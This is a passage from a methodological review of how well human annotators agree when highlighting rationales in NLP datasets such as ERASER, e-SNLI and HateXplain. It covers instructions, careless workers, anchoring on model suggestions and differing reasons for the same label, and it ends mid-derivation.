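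The disagreement was also concentrated in that joke. A word that $c$ of 18 people marked produces $c(18-c)$ pairs who disagree about it. Adding these up for the dragging group, using Sullivan and colleagues' counts for each word, gives 3,236 disagreements over the whole review. The joke accounts for 54% of them, because between four and six people marked most of it. The words after "worst" in "worst movie I have seen" account for only 9%. Alpha for this review was 0.16 with dragging, and it would have been 0.30 if the review had stopped before the joke.

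### Evidence for the other label

Some participants marked the evidence for their label and then marked words that might suggest the opposite label. The median participant marked 10.3% to 12.9% of the words as supporting evidence and 3.5% to 4.8% as opposing evidence. Alpha was 0.27 to 0.29 for the supporting evidence and 0.19 to 0.26 for the opposing evidence. The extra task did not improve agreement on the supporting evidence.

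The lower agreement on opposing evidence is unsurprising, since some reviews contain hardly any. In the short negative review, seven people in each of two groups marked "Madsen fans" as a positive sign, although the reviewer was warning those fans to stay away. Only two people marked it in the group asked to choose words that would also suggest the label in other reviews.

In two of the three groups, 72.2% and 77.8% of participants also used the same word at least once to support both "positive" and "negative". In the phrase "not very interesting", for example, the three words together support "negative", while "interesting" alone looks like support for "positive". An annotator who marks only the adjective has marked the right place in the text but a word that suggests the wrong label, and token-level agreement doesn't measure this error.

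The two-sided task was also expensive. It took about 3.8 times as long as labelling alone, compared with about 2.5 times for ordinary rationales.

### Giving annotators a test for importance

Chiang and Lee found an instruction that improved agreement. They chose 100 questions from CoS-E and 100 sentences from SST-2, a dataset of short film-review extracts, and kept only items with a correct and obvious label. Three workers on Mechanical Turk annotated each item under each of seven instructions. The workers saw the label and gave every word a 1 or a 0.

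Four of the instructions varied the wording, asking for "words" or "parts" that either support the label or are critical for predicting it. Two more used the "parts" and "support" wording and added four worked examples, which showed either as few words as possible or complete phrases. The last instruction told workers to mark a word if removing it would lower their confidence in the label.

| Instruction | SST-2: share marked | SST-2: stop words among marks | CoS-E: share marked | CoS-E: stop words among marks |
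|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words that support the label | 36% | 21% | 32% | 17% |
| Words critical for predicting it | 29% | 17% | 43% | 24% |
| Parts that support the label | 32% | 24% | 30% | 17% |
| Parts critical for predicting it | 38% | 27% | 36% | 19% |
| Parts that support it, with short examples | 36% | 24% | 33% | 16% |
| Parts that support it, with long examples | 45% | 28% | 38% | 24% |
| Words whose removal lowers confidence | 21% | 10% | 20% | 10% |

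The removal-test instruction produced the shortest rationales on both datasets. On SST-2 it also produced a much higher kappa between workers than the other six instructions. Swapping "words" for "parts" had no consistent effect on rationale length, probably because workers didn't notice the intended difference in meaning.

The worked examples didn't improve agreement. They did affect how much text workers highlighted, but less consistently than Chiang and Lee suggest when they write that workers followed the examples. Workers who saw long examples marked more than workers who saw short ones. But the short examples were meant to show the minimum, and workers who saw them marked 36% of an SST-2 sentence, compared with 32% for workers who had the same wording and no examples.

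On CoS-E, most of the pattern in agreement disappeared. Kappa was fairly high whatever the instruction, so the removal test had less disagreement to reduce. Chiang and Lee offer two possible reasons, which the experiment can't separate: the questions are shorter, and people's common sense varies less than their taste in films.

### Why the two experiments seem to disagree

The results of Sullivan and colleagues and of Chiang and Lee differ less than their conclusions do. Sullivan and colleagues conclude that instructions have only a small effect, while Chiang and Lee conclude that they matter a great deal. Most of Sullivan and colleagues' instructions asked for "important" or supporting text in different ways, and none told participants how to decide whether a particular word qualified. Chiang and Lee's rewordings didn't explain this either, and they didn't produce good agreement. Only the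 removal test gave annotators a procedure they could apply to one word at a time.

The general instruction doesn't quite fit this explanation, because agreement stayed low even though annotators had a criterion, which was whether the phrase would suggest the same label in another review. That criterion can exclude a phrase like "Madsen fans", but it excludes none of the ordinary praise and criticism and doesn't help annotators decide where a phrase should end. The removal test excludes "the" and "of" almost everywhere, and the share of stop words was lowest under it. Asking for "words" in the clicking experiment probably had a similar effect.

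The studies also selected annotators differently, which matters because precise instructions only help people who read them. Chiang and Lee hand-picked workers for the instruction experiment after ten trial tasks, while Sullivan and colleagues relied on a tutorial, two quiz questions and an approval rating.

The removal test would probably also work less well on a full film review. SST-2 items are so short that removing one word can change the sentiment. In a review with four equally negative sentences, a strict annotator could mark almost nothing, because removing any one word leaves plenty of other evidence. Another annotator might consider each sentence by itself and mark all four. None of these experiments applied the removal test to long texts.

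### Careless workers

Chiang and Lee hand-picked their workers because some workers they had first recruited on Mechanical Turk sent in submissions with no marked words. They had recruited three groups, requiring that earlier clients had approved more than 80%, 90% or 95% of a worker's tasks. Although the instructions warned that empty submissions would be rejected, about 17% of the CoS-E submissions from the 80% group were empty, compared with about 1.7% from the 95% group.

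Empty submissions are easy to catch, but in all three groups Chiang and Lee found other bad submissions that are harder to catch. Some workers marked only the first word, some marked what looked like random stop words and punctuation, and others missed obvious evidence. Hiring workers with Mechanical Turk's "Master" qualification didn't solve the problem.

Working time was not a reliable warning sign. Chiang and Lee expected an item to take about 40 seconds. On CoS-E, the average rose from 22 seconds in the 80% group to 52 in the 95% group, but on SST-2 it fell from 71 to 30. Times in the 80% group on SST-2 varied widely, with about a third of annotators taking less than 30 seconds and another third taking more than 90.

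Careless annotators could lower measured agreement considerably. If careful annotators have a pairwise kappa of 0.60 and one worker in six marks words at random, the mean kappa would fall to about 0.42, because only about 69% of pairs would consist of two careful workers and the rest would agree only at chance level. If only 1.7% of workers marked at random, the mean would be 0.58.

The criteria for choosing CoS-E and e-SNLI workers were not published, so workers who skipped the reading could have affected either dataset. Skipped reading is a less likely explanation for the low agreement on rationales among Sullivan and colleagues' participants, who had approval ratings of at least 95% and agreed almost unanimously on labels, which is hard to do without reading the text.

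### An alpha of 0.3 and a kappa of 0.712

Sullivan and colleagues argue that agreement this low calls into question the use of human rationales as the correct answers when scoring models, and they cite ERASER as an example. ERASER's own figure for film reviews is 0.712. Both studies had people highlight film reviews, but they differed in almost every other way.

| | Sullivan and colleagues | ERASER film reviews | Likely effect on the gap |
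|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Participants with each other | Each annotator with the majority of two | Explains about half of it |
| Coefficient | Alpha | Kappa | Very small |
| Annotators | 18 for each version, with no screening on highlights | Two, after a trial on six reviews | Probably widens it |
| Instruction | Six published wordings | All evidence; wording not published | Small, unless ERASER's wording was unusually precise |
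| Interface | Clicking and dragging | Not described | Unknown |
| Reviews | Ten, averaging 225 words, two of them ambiguous | 96, from a dataset averaging 774 tokens with clear verdicts | Works in both directions |

The largest adjustment is for comparing annotators with the majority rather than with each other. The earlier estimate put ERASER's kappa between two annotators at 0.46 to 0.51. Conversely, if two people each mark 14% of a review and have a pairwise kappa of 0.30, each would score about 0.53 against the tokens they both marked. The fair comparison is therefore roughly 0.3 with 0.5 for agreement between two annotators, or 0.5 with 0.7 for agreement with their combined labels.

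The choice of agreement coefficient makes little difference. For two of Sullivan and colleagues' participants, who marked 8.8% and 18.2% of the words, an alpha of 0.30 corresponds to a kappa of about 0.31.

The ambiguous reviews cannot explain much of the remaining gap either. Dropping the two reviews with the lowest agreement under each instruction raises first-round alpha only to between 0.31 and 0.38. ERASER's reviews are also much longer, but if length had any effect, it should have lowered ERASER's figure, since long reviews had some of the lowest agreement in Sullivan and colleagues' experiment.

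The two annotators are therefore the most plausible source of the rest. DeYoung and colleagues had each of them mark six trial reviews and compared the results with the team's own marks. The paper doesn't report whether anyone failed this trial or received corrections, but either would have brought the annotators closer to the team's idea of a rationale, and so to each other. Each then marked up to 200 reviews, enough to settle into a routine, whereas Sullivan and colleagues' participants marked ten each.

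Chance could also explain the result, because it comes from only one pair of annotators. The four annotators in Zaidan and colleagues' study had clearly different habits, and ERASER's pair may have happened to have similar ones. Scoring them on 96 reviews makes the figure for that pair more precise but doesn't show how closely another pair would agree.

ERASER's annotators may also have marked larger units. Phrases in ERASER's all-evidence validation reviews averaged about 13 tokens, whereas Sullivan and colleagues' participants who could drag to highlight text most often marked two words. People who mark whole clauses have fewer places to stop, and punctuation often marks those places.

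A small experiment could settle most of this. Researchers could give ERASER's test reviews to a dozen new annotators who have only the published instructions, and to another dozen who have first completed the trial on six reviews. If pairwise kappa were near 0.3 in the first group and near 0.5 in the second, the trial would account for the difference.

### Asking why one label and not another

Annotators may also disagree because they are answering slightly different questions. Someone explaining why a person is a surgeon could list everything medical about them, or only what separates surgeons from other doctors. In *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023) tested a way to make the question explicit. They took 100 short biographies of dentists, nurses, physicians, psychologists and surgeons, and hired three annotators from Prolific for each biography and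 question.

The plain question asked why the biography describes the person as, say, a surgeon, while the contrastive one asked why it describes a surgeon rather than a physician. Annotators marked eight words on average for the plain question and four for the contrastive one. In one surgeon's biography, they marked "medical degree" only for the plain question, which makes sense because physicians have medical degrees too.

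Agreement hardly changed when annotators were asked a different question. Eberle and colleagues calculated kappa within the group given each question and between the two groups, and the three sets of scores were similar for each occupation. Between the groups, kappa ranged from 0.4 for physicians to 0.73 for dentists. That is high for rationales of such different lengths, because kappa can't exceed 0.67 when one rationale is twice as long as the other. The four words in the shorter rationales must mostly have been among the eight in the longer ones. The score for dentists is above 0.67, so their rationales must have differed less in length.

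Agreement depended more on the occupation than on the question annotators were asked. Biographies of dentists and surgeons contained words like "dental" and "surgery", and annotators picked them every time. Only half of the physicians' biographies contained "medical" or "medicine", and annotators marked those words 60–70% of the time when they appeared.

It is hard to conclude that contrast has no effect on agreement, because the researchers describe screening annotators only for the contrastive question. They thought this task was harder to understand, so they gave its annotators a pilot of five easy biographies and excluded people whose kappa with others was below 0.5. Screening people on agreement raises agreement, so it could have hidden a drop caused by the contrastive question.

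The plain question was also partly contrastive, because its guidelines listed all five occupations and told annotators to leave out generic words. An annotator who knows that everyone in the set works in medicine has a good reason to skip "hospital", even if nobody mentions physicians.

A contrastive question probably adds little for film reviews, because "positive" has only one alternative. It could be more useful in e-SNLI, which has three labels. The words that show why a pair is neutral rather than a contradiction may differ from those that show why it is neutral rather than an entailment.

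### Checking highlights that a model proposed

Annotators can check existing highlights instead of marking text from scratch. The alpha of 0.84 in *Learning to Explain* comes from two people who checked a language model's highlights on 195 SST-2 sentences. This is clear from the appendix, but the main text describes the test data as "independently annotated", so someone who read only the main text would think both people had started from unmarked sentences.

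Suppose two annotators would have a kappa of $\kappa_0$ if they worked from scratch. Now each receives the same proposal, keeps it unchanged on a share $q$ of the texts, and starts again on the others. When both keep it, their rationales are identical and kappa is 1. If the proposal resembles each person's own marks about as much as those marks resemble each other, the average over all texts is

$$\bar\kappa = q^2 + (1-q^2)\,\kappa_0$$

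Two people reach an agreement of 0.84 if each keeps 88% of the proposals when $\kappa_0 = 0.30$, or about 82% when $\kappa_0 = 0.50$. Nobody has published how often the two checkers changed anything, so these numbers only illustrate how easily a high figure can arise.

Careful annotators could have rejected some of the model's proposals. *Learning to Explain* compared the model's SST-2 highlights with those of people working without a proposal, and found a precision of 0.58 and a recall of 0.77. Those people had therefore left out about two in five of the tokens that the model highlighted.

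Checkers might keep a proposal out of laziness, but they might also see nothing wrong with it. It may include evidence they would have missed, or they may have no preference between it and the alternatives. An annotator who would be equally happy with "worst" or "worst movie" has no reason to change either one, so two such annotators will agree whenever they see the same proposal.

The more worrying reason is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a value one has already seen. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, gave crowd workers a language model's suggestions on subjective labelling tasks. The workers were no faster than those without suggestions but felt more confident, and they followed the suggestions so often that the distribution of labels changed significantly. Language models also scored higher when evaluated against these labels.

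Suggestions seem safer when a task has a definite right answer. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (2016) describes a 1993 study in which people who corrected a program's part-of-speech tags agreed more than people who tagged from scratch. *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation* (Mikulová, Straka and colleagues, 2023) found that starting from an accurate program's output made grammatical annotation faster and more consistent without lowering its quality. It is much harder to show that "I have seen" does or doesn't belong in a rationale than to show that a grammatical tag is wrong, so someone checking a suggested rationale has less reason to object.

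In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), students without expert training corrected many of the labels that a model suggested.

*Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains* (2019) provides the most useful check, comparing experts who saw a model's suggestions with experts who didn't. Those who saw suggestions ended up closer to the model's output, a sign of bias. But the bias was mild, because an expert with suggestions and an expert without them agreed as well as two experts without them. The 0.84 figure could be tested the same way by having a third person mark the 195 sentences from scratch. If this person's agreement with the checkers were close to 0.84, the figure would reflect a shared view of the evidence, but if it were close to 0.3, the checkers would mostly be agreeing with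 the model.

*LiTEx* (2025) includes a comparison of this kind on e-SNLI, although its annotators saw a written explanation instead of proposed highlights. Two people received 201 sentence pairs, each with its label and an explanation, and highlighted the words that supported the explanation. Their intersection over union was 0.889 with each other but only 0.659 and 0.712 with the original highlights. On a single pair of sentences, those values would correspond to F1 scores of 0.94, 0.79 and 0.83. The estimate for two of the original e-SNLI workers, who had the label but no explanation, was 0.67.

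Part of the high agreement probably arises because e-SNLI's explanations repeat many of the highlighted words, which the two new annotators could look for. But both annotators also knew from the explanation which argument to support, whereas the original workers could each choose their own.

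## When annotators have different reasons for the same label

Two annotators who support a label with different arguments will usually mark different words. It is tempting to reason in the other direction too, and to conclude from different marks that the annotators disagree about what is relevant. Written out in full, that argument has four steps:

1. Two annotators give a text the same label and follow the same instructions.
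2. They mark different words.
3. The words each of them marked show what that person considered relevant to the label.
4. Therefore, they have different ideas of what is relevant.

Agreement scores can show that annotators marked different tokens, but it is much harder to justify concluding that they disagreed about which tokens were relevant. A token lowers agreement only if one annotator marked it and the other left it blank. A mark is fairly good evidence that the annotator considered the token relevant, or at least part of a relevant phrase, but a blank is much weaker evidence that the annotator considered it irrelevant.

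Annotators can leave relevant words unhighlighted because they have already highlighted equally good evidence, or because they usually highlight only "worst" where others highlight "worst movie".

If annotators receive the label in advance, their highlights are less reliable evidence of what they think. A worker who has to justify "neutral" will find something to highlight, whether or not they would have chosen that label themselves. For this reason, Xu and colleagues asked their legal experts to predict each outcome instead of telling them how the court had ruled.

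The e-SNLI workers received the label, and some of them probably disagreed with it. For *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026) collected five new judgments on each of 225 sentence pairs that the corpus behind e-SNLI lists as neutral. The new majority label was entailment for 31 of them (14%). The researchers had selected pairs whose labels might change when a photograph replaces the premise, so the share in the whole corpus could be quite different.

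### Two contradictions in one pair of sentences

One e-SNLI pair in *LiTEx* contains two contradictions. The premise describes "five girls and two guys" crossing an overpass, and the hypothesis is "The three men sit and talk about their lives." The explanation in the dataset is "Three is not two." Another annotator could just as well have written that people crossing an overpass are not sitting down.

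Suppose two workers highlight the words that make the same sentence pair a contradiction. One marks "two" and "three", and the other marks "crossing" and "sit". Both follow e-SNLI's rule for contradictions, which requires at least one word from each sentence. Their highlights don't overlap, so their F1 is 0. Across the sentence pair's 20 tokens, including punctuation, their kappa is −0.11, slightly worse than chance. This is an example of within-label variation, where annotators give the same label for different reasons.

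If a third worker also picks the numbers, the majority rationale will be "two" and "three", without the contradiction between crossing and sitting. Anyone who later marks "crossing" and "sit" will score 0 against the dataset, despite having found a valid reason.

The highlights don't show why a worker left out the numbers. The worker may have noticed both contradictions and stopped after one, which Camburu and colleagues allowed for contradictory pairs, or may have overlooked the numbers. A strict reader might also reject one of the contradictions. For example, people in a car can sit while they cross an overpass, so "sit" arguably doesn't prove a contradiction. Only workers who reject a contradiction disagree with their colleagues about relevance, but their highlights look the same as those of workers who stopped early or overlooked it.

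### Eight kinds of reason

Written explanations give more information about why annotators chose a label. *LiTEx* sorts e-SNLI's explanations into the eight categories below. Only the last two draw on knowledge from outside the sentence pair.

| Category | What the explanation relies on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference | Two phrases refer to the same person or thing | The person biking is the naked man in the premise |
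| Syntactic | The hypothesis restates the premise in a different form | "The women were walking downtown" rephrases a longer sentence |
| Semantic | The meanings of words | A red plaid hat is a type of hat |
| Pragmatic | Something the text implies without stating it | A girl who takes off her shoes is barefoot |
| Absence of mention | The premise does not mention something | The premise says nothing about a lake |
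| Logical structure conflict | Numbers, quantifiers or conditions that constrain each other | Three is not two |
| Factual knowledge | Everyday facts | Not all houses have swimming pools |
| Inferential knowledge | Social norms and typical causes | A blue dress doesn't make a girl a flower girl |

One trained annotator categorised the explanations for 1,002 randomly chosen sentence pairs. Three workers had explained each pair, and the researchers split any explanation that gave more than one reason, which raised the number of explanations from 3,006 to 3,108. For 613 pairs (61%), the explanations fell into more than one category.

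| Label | Sentence pairs | One category | Two categories | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 345 | 22.0% | 51.9% | 26.1% |
| Neutral | 327 | 52.3% | 42.5% | 5.1% |
| Contradiction | 330 | 43.0% | 47.3% | 9.7% |

Some of this variety comes from errors in categorising the explanations. When two people sorted a separate set of 201 explanations, they chose the same category 89% of the time, with a kappa of 0.86. They would agree about that often if each independently miscategorised 6% of the explanations. At that error rate, about 16% of the pairs with a single true category would appear to have two. Correcting for this lowers the 61% to about 54%.

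The higher figure for entailment may also depend on how the categories divide the possible reasons. Semantic, syntactic and pragmatic explanations mostly support entailment, and the two people sometimes confused semantic explanations with syntactic ones. There are therefore more ways to put two similar explanations of an entailment in different categories.

A more basic limitation is that the categories describe kinds of reasons, so one category can include many different reasons. In one pair, the hypothesis is that a person is near a pile of coconuts. One worker wrote that being "with" a pile implies being near it, which counts as semantic. Another wrote that if the person is with the pile on the ground, they are near it, which counts as inferential knowledge. These reasons are practically the same but fall into different categories. The third worker wrote that a person near a pile of coconuts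 would be standing outside, which is a different reason but also counts as inferential knowledge. The 61% may therefore overestimate or underestimate how often workers had different reasons.

The explanations also show that workers can highlight the same words for different reasons. In another example from *LiTEx*, two workers both highlighted "sweatshirt" and "tank top". One explained that people don't usually wear the two together, and the other that nobody wears a tank top in Alaska. Their highlights would still get a perfect agreement score.

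Still, the highlights depend somewhat on the kind of reason. Workers who gave syntactic explanations highlighted the most words, while those who drew on outside knowledge highlighted few. Two workers with different reasons may therefore differ in how much they highlight as well as where. Workers who explained that the premise didn't mention something highlighted very few words in it, but this is partly because most of these explanations justify "neutral", and e-SNLI's software blocked highlighting in the premise of neutral pairs.

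### Highlighting with the explanation supplied

If different reasons cause different highlights, people with the same reason should highlight the same words. *LiTEx* comes close to testing this, because the two annotators in its highlight study worked from the original explanations of 201 e-SNLI items. They agreed much more closely with each other (an IoU of 0.889) than with the workers who wrote the explanations (0.659 and 0.712).

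The comparison with the original workers is more useful because they had the same explanations in mind. Converted to F1, the two lower values average about 0.81. The estimated F1 for two e-SNLI workers, who could each have had a different argument, is 0.67. F1 is therefore about 0.14 higher when the argument is the same, which is roughly two fifths of the gap between 0.67 and perfect agreement.

This probably overestimates how much the argument matters, since the explanations repeat many of the highlighted words. The 0.67 also comes from different sentence pairs. Even with these limits, different arguments probably account for a substantial part of the disagreement in e-SNLI, and people who have the same argument in mind still don't mark quite the same words.

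The two new annotators agreed with each other more closely than with the original workers, so the explanation alone can't have determined what they highlighted. They must have had something else in common, such as the project's instructions or conversations about where a highlight should end. The more than 6,000 e-SNLI workers had no such contact. The new annotators' IoU of 0.889 may therefore be much higher than strangers would reach with the same explanations.

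The neutral pairs could also have widened the gap if the new annotators were allowed to highlight the premises, which the original software prevented.

The 201 items may also contain only 67 different sentence pairs, with three explanations each, because the researchers chose the 201 explanations that way for their check of the categories. The study did not have the same two people highlight without an explanation, so their agreement might have been nearly as high without one. A better experiment would give some annotators only the label, others the same explanation, and a third group conflicting explanations. The highlights should then differ most in the third group.

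### Reasons when annotators choose their own labels

The e-SNLI workers might have given varied reasons only because they were justifying a label someone else had chosen. In *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the LiTEx categories to LiveNLI and VariErr, two datasets in which each annotator chose a label and then explained it. They picked four annotators from each dataset and checked how often two explanations of the same item fell into the same category.

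| How the four labels split | VariErr: same category | LiveNLI: same category |
|---|---|---|
| All four the same | 76% | 62% |
| Three against one | 60% | 56% |
| Two against two | 56% | 60% |
| Two, one and one | 50% | 54% |

Even when all four annotators had freely chosen the same label, 24% of the pairs of explanations in VariErr and 38% in LiveNLI fell into different categories. The counts for e-SNLI imply a figure of about 45%, since an item's three explanations form three pairs, all of which match if the item has one category, one of which matches if it has two, and none of which match if it has three. Supplied labels may therefore add some variety but cannot be the only source. The comparison is loose because the LiveNLI figure comes from just 25 items, and items with unanimous labels are probably easier to explain.

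Annotators who chose different labels also gave the same kind of reason surprisingly often. When four annotators split two against two, two of the six possible pairs share a label and four don't. If only pairs with the same label gave the same kind of reason, at most 33% of all pairs would match. In LiveNLI, 60% of all pairs matched, so at least 40% of the pairs with different labels must have matched too. The minimum for VariErr is 34%.

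In one LiveNLI item, the premise describes an author who starts with hunches about what can go wrong in managing an agency and what would count as evidence for or against them. The hypothesis is that the hunches were unrealistic. Two annotators pointed out that the premise doesn't say whether the hunches were realistic, but one chose "neutral" and the other "contradiction". Two others chose "contradiction" for different reasons. One thought that someone planning to write about a topic probably knows something about it, and the other thought the author had given supporting evidence.

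Hong and colleagues conclude that annotators differ more in their reasons than in their labels. In both datasets, pairs of annotators who chose the same category of explanation agreed fairly well on the label, while pairs who chose the same label agreed less on the category. But this difference is partly built into the scheme. Most explanations based on absence of mention go with "neutral", for example, so the category often determines the label. The label is much less likely to determine the category, because there are eight categories and only three labels.

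Individual annotators also preferred different kinds of reasons. In LiveNLI, one annotator relied on inferential knowledge in 54% of explanations and another in only 16%. In VariErr, the shares ranged from 12% to 30%. This could be the bias towards certain kinds of evidence that Zaidan and Eisner's model of annotators could not represent.

However, some of these preferences may reflect how annotators write. In one item, the premise and hypothesis give different phone numbers for the same man. One annotator wrote only that the numbers didn't match. The annotator who favored inferential knowledge added that the man could have several numbers, but the one in the premise was probably his only contact number. Both would presumably have highlighted the same digits.

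### Changing the evidence

Riedler and colleagues compared specific reasons instead of categories. Their annotators judged a hypothesis against a sentence and later against the photograph the sentence described, explaining their choice each time. The researchers then classified 850 pairs of explanations by hand.

| | Same reason | Different reason |
|---|---|---|
| Same label | 234 | 157 |
| Different label | 14 | 414 |

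The other 31 pairs fit none of these groups, most likely because the explanations were too short or vague to classify. When annotators kept the same label, they changed their reason in 157 of 391 cases (40%). One annotator chose "contradiction" both times, first because a girl was playing instead of learning, and then because her parents weren't in the picture.

Each of these pairs comes from one person looking at two kinds of evidence, so the 40% doesn't measure disagreement between people. The researchers also left out the 55 of their 225 items where the photograph had not changed the pattern of disagreement, which probably makes changes look more common than they are. But these annotators chose their own labels, and an unchanged label still didn't reliably show whether the reason had changed.

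The two studies found very different rates of people having the same reason but different labels. In Riedler and colleagues' data, this happened in only 3% of cases with different labels (14 of 428), compared with at least 34% to 40% of pairings in the evenly split items that Hong and colleagues studied. Part of the difference arises because switching from a sentence to a photograph gives people new reasons. The definition of "same reason" probably matters as much, since two annotators who each say something is missing from the premise share a category even if they have different things in mind.

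### The same evidence with different labels

Annotators can also highlight the same words but choose different labels. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) studies this in HateXplain, where three crowd workers label each post as hate speech, offensive or normal and highlight the words that justify their choice.

The analysis covers posts where the workers were split between "hate speech" and "offensive" and nobody chose "normal". On each post, two workers share a label and the third chose the other one. Pairs with the same label can be compared fairly with pairs with different labels because both kinds come from the same posts.

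The mean IoU was 0.586 for pairs of workers who chose different labels and 0.568 for pairs who chose the same label, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.77). Of the pairs with different labels, 58% had an IoU above 0.5, and some marked exactly the same tokens.

Muhumuza and colleagues think that the workers saw the same evidence but had different thresholds for hate speech. They argue that careless reading would have lowered the overlap between the highlights of workers who disagreed. This argument rules out some forms of carelessness, such as marking random words. But a worker who highlights a slur without reading the rest of the post would still overlap heavily with a careful colleague, and might well choose a different label. The researchers say that three workers per post are too few to separate different thresholds from noise.

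The finding may not apply to other datasets, because "hate speech" and "offensive" are closely related labels. The same insult can support either label, depending on how bad the worker thinks it is. Film reviews are a harder test because evidence that a review is positive should not normally be evidence that it is negative.

Two of Zaidan and colleagues' annotators marked the same four passages for opposite labels, and some of these may be cases of this kind. One passage compares the film *Beloved* to "an incredibly difficult chamber drama paired with a ghost story". A reader could take that as a recommendation or a warning, depending on whether they like difficult dramas.

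This happened in only four passages, but there were few chances for it because the annotators chose their own labels for just 50 reviews, and any two of them agreed on at least 92% of labels.

Annotators can agree that a phrase matters but disagree about how much it matters or which label it supports. Highlights don't distinguish these judgments, so annotators with a high agreement score may have understood the evidence differently, and those with a low score may still have agreed about what was relevant.

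### Two legal experts

Xu and colleagues' study of human rights cases avoids several of the problems with crowd workers. The two experts helped write the guidelines and practised on 10 cases before they marked the 40 used to measure agreement. Their disagreements are unlikely to come from carelessness, and nobody had given them a label to justify.

The annotators still agreed poorly on rationales, with a mean kappa of 0.24. Most of the 76 kappas, one for each combination of a case and an alleged violation, were between 0 and 0.4, and three were negative.

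With the experts' help, Xu and colleagues drew up a classification of possible causes. One group of causes lies in the material:

- **Ambiguity:** the law allows several readings.
- **Flaws in the text:** a court official's summary of the facts is repetitive or unclear.
- **Missing context:** the annotators need information that the task doesn't provide.

The other group lies in the annotators:

- **Noise:** they make slips, or the software gets in their way.
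- **Subjectivity:** they have different opinions, training or experience.
- **Change over time:** their own views change, or the case law does.

The researchers could not observe most of these causes directly, so they tested whether kappa varied with case features that might indicate them.

| Possible cause | Feature | Mean kappa without it | Mean kappa with it | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | The judges' vote was split | 0.218 | 0.344 | 0.002 |
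| Ambiguity | The court lists it as a key case | 0.242 | 0.249 | 0.856 |
| Missing context | The court's database omits the allegation | 0.278 | 0.086 | below 0.001 |
| Missing context | The allegation concerns Article 6 | 0.260 | 0.150 | 0.020 |
| Subjectivity | The experts predicted different outcomes | 0.225 | 0.341 | 0.038 |
| Subjectivity | Only one expert knew the case | 0.239 | 0.260 | 0.651 |

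The largest difference is for allegations missing from the court's database, which the researchers had to add by hand. These are mostly secondary allegations. The experts said they needed to know whether an allegation was the main one, because this changed how they read the facts, but the task didn't include this information. They had a similar problem with Article 6, the right to a fair trial, because it has many parts and the task didn't indicate which one the applicant meant.

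In these cases, the experts probably did have different ideas of what was relevant, but only because each had to guess what the question was. The argument at the start of this section assumes that annotators with the same instructions are doing the same task, and that assumption fails here.

Xu and colleagues conclude that disagreements mainly come from this kind of missing information, but their figures support a weaker claim. Excluding the omitted allegations would raise the mean kappa only from 0.24 to 0.28, which is still low. Missing information made agreement much worse in some cases, but it does not explain the poor agreement in the rest, unless the task was just as vague there in ways nobody measured.

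The result for different predictions may be another case of the same evidence leading to different conclusions. The experts said they sometimes selected the same facts but interpreted them differently. However, the paper's definition of this variable is the reverse of how the paper interprets it. If the definition is right, the higher kappa of 0.341 belongs to the cases where the experts made the same prediction.

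The averages show that the definition is probably a slip. For the overall mean to be 0.24, the group with a mean of 0.341 can contain only about 10 of the 76 combinations. If those were the ones with matching predictions, two specialists would have given opposite answers to nearly 90% of yes-or-no questions, which is hardly believable. The table above therefore follows the paper's interpretation. (The definition of the familiarity variable has the same problem, but its two means barely differ.)

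About 10 combinations provide only weak evidence, though. The researchers ran seven tests, including one on the number of paragraphs, so with the usual correction for multiple tests, a p-value has to be below about 0.007. Only the results for omitted allegations and split votes meet that threshold. The split-vote result is puzzling because the experts agreed more on cases that had divided the judges. Xu and colleagues suggest that the law on those questions may have become settled by the time the experts read the cases.

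### Differences between demographic groups

If people have different ideas of relevance, some of the differences might be related to their backgrounds. *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (2023) compares the rationales of six demographic groups, including younger and older white annotators and younger Black annotators. The researchers calculated token F1 between the groups' rationales, using only texts with full label agreement. They also compared each group's rationales with rationales drawn at random from the other five groups, and repeated the draw 20 times.

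White annotators' rationales were more similar to other people's on average, while young Black annotators' were less similar, especially when they judged whether a text was positive or negative. Poor highlighting alone can't explain this, because young Black annotators' agreement with other groups was not unusually low on CoS-E's common-sense questions. Older white annotators tended to agree more with the other groups, most clearly on CoS-E.

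Agreement between groups also varied by task and was higher on DynaSent, a dataset of short texts labelled for sentiment, than on CoS-E. Chiang and Lee found fairly high agreement on CoS-E, but they used hand-picked workers and questions with obvious answers. Ideas of common sense may differ more across a broader set of people and questions.

Everyone agreed on the labels, so these differences can't come from people defending opposite conclusions. They could still come from marking habits, and comparing how much text each group marks would help show whether they do.

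A group's low agreement with other groups is also ambiguous unless you know how well its own members agree. If young Black annotators had an F1 of 0.50 with outsiders and 0.65 with one another, that would suggest they share a view of the evidence that other groups lack. If both figures were 0.50, the group's members would vary more, and its average would be a poor guide to how any one of them reads a text.

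## Separating error, habit and stable difference

An annotator labels a film review negative and highlights "The script is dreadful" but not "I walked out after an hour". One round of annotation can't show whether the omission reflects an error, a habit or a stable difference between annotators.

Researchers can get more information by having the annotator mark the review again some weeks later, or by pointing to the sentence and asking whether it supports the label. The likely answers depend on the reason for the blank:

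| Why the sentence is blank | Marked in a second round? | Accepted when someone points to it? |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked | Quite possibly | Yes |
| One good reason was enough | Sometimes, in place of the other sentence | Yes |
| Habit of marking very little | Rarely | Yes |
| Not considered evidence | Rarely | No |

### Marking the same text twice

In one of Sullivan and colleagues' groups, 18 people who could drag across words marked a review that begins "This has to be the worst movie I have seen." Nine of them marked "seen". Perhaps nine people always include the end of a phrase like this and nine never do, or perhaps all 18 include it about half the time. Both explanations fit the data from the first round, in which 72 of the 153 possible pairs agree about the word. If the same people marked the review again, everyone would repeat their choice in the first case, but only about half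 would in the second.

Intra-annotator agreement is the agreement of one annotator with their own earlier marks on the same text. To see what it adds, split the variation in marks into three parts that sum to 1. Let $S$ be the part that all annotators share, $P$ the part that is personal but stable, and $M$ the part that changes from one occasion to the next. Two different people have only $S$ in common, while one person on two occasions has both $S$ and $P$. If everyone marks a similar amount of text, then approximately

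$$\kappa_{\text{inter}} = S, \qquad \kappa_{\text{intra}} = S + P, \qquad M = 1 - \kappa_{\text{intra}}$$

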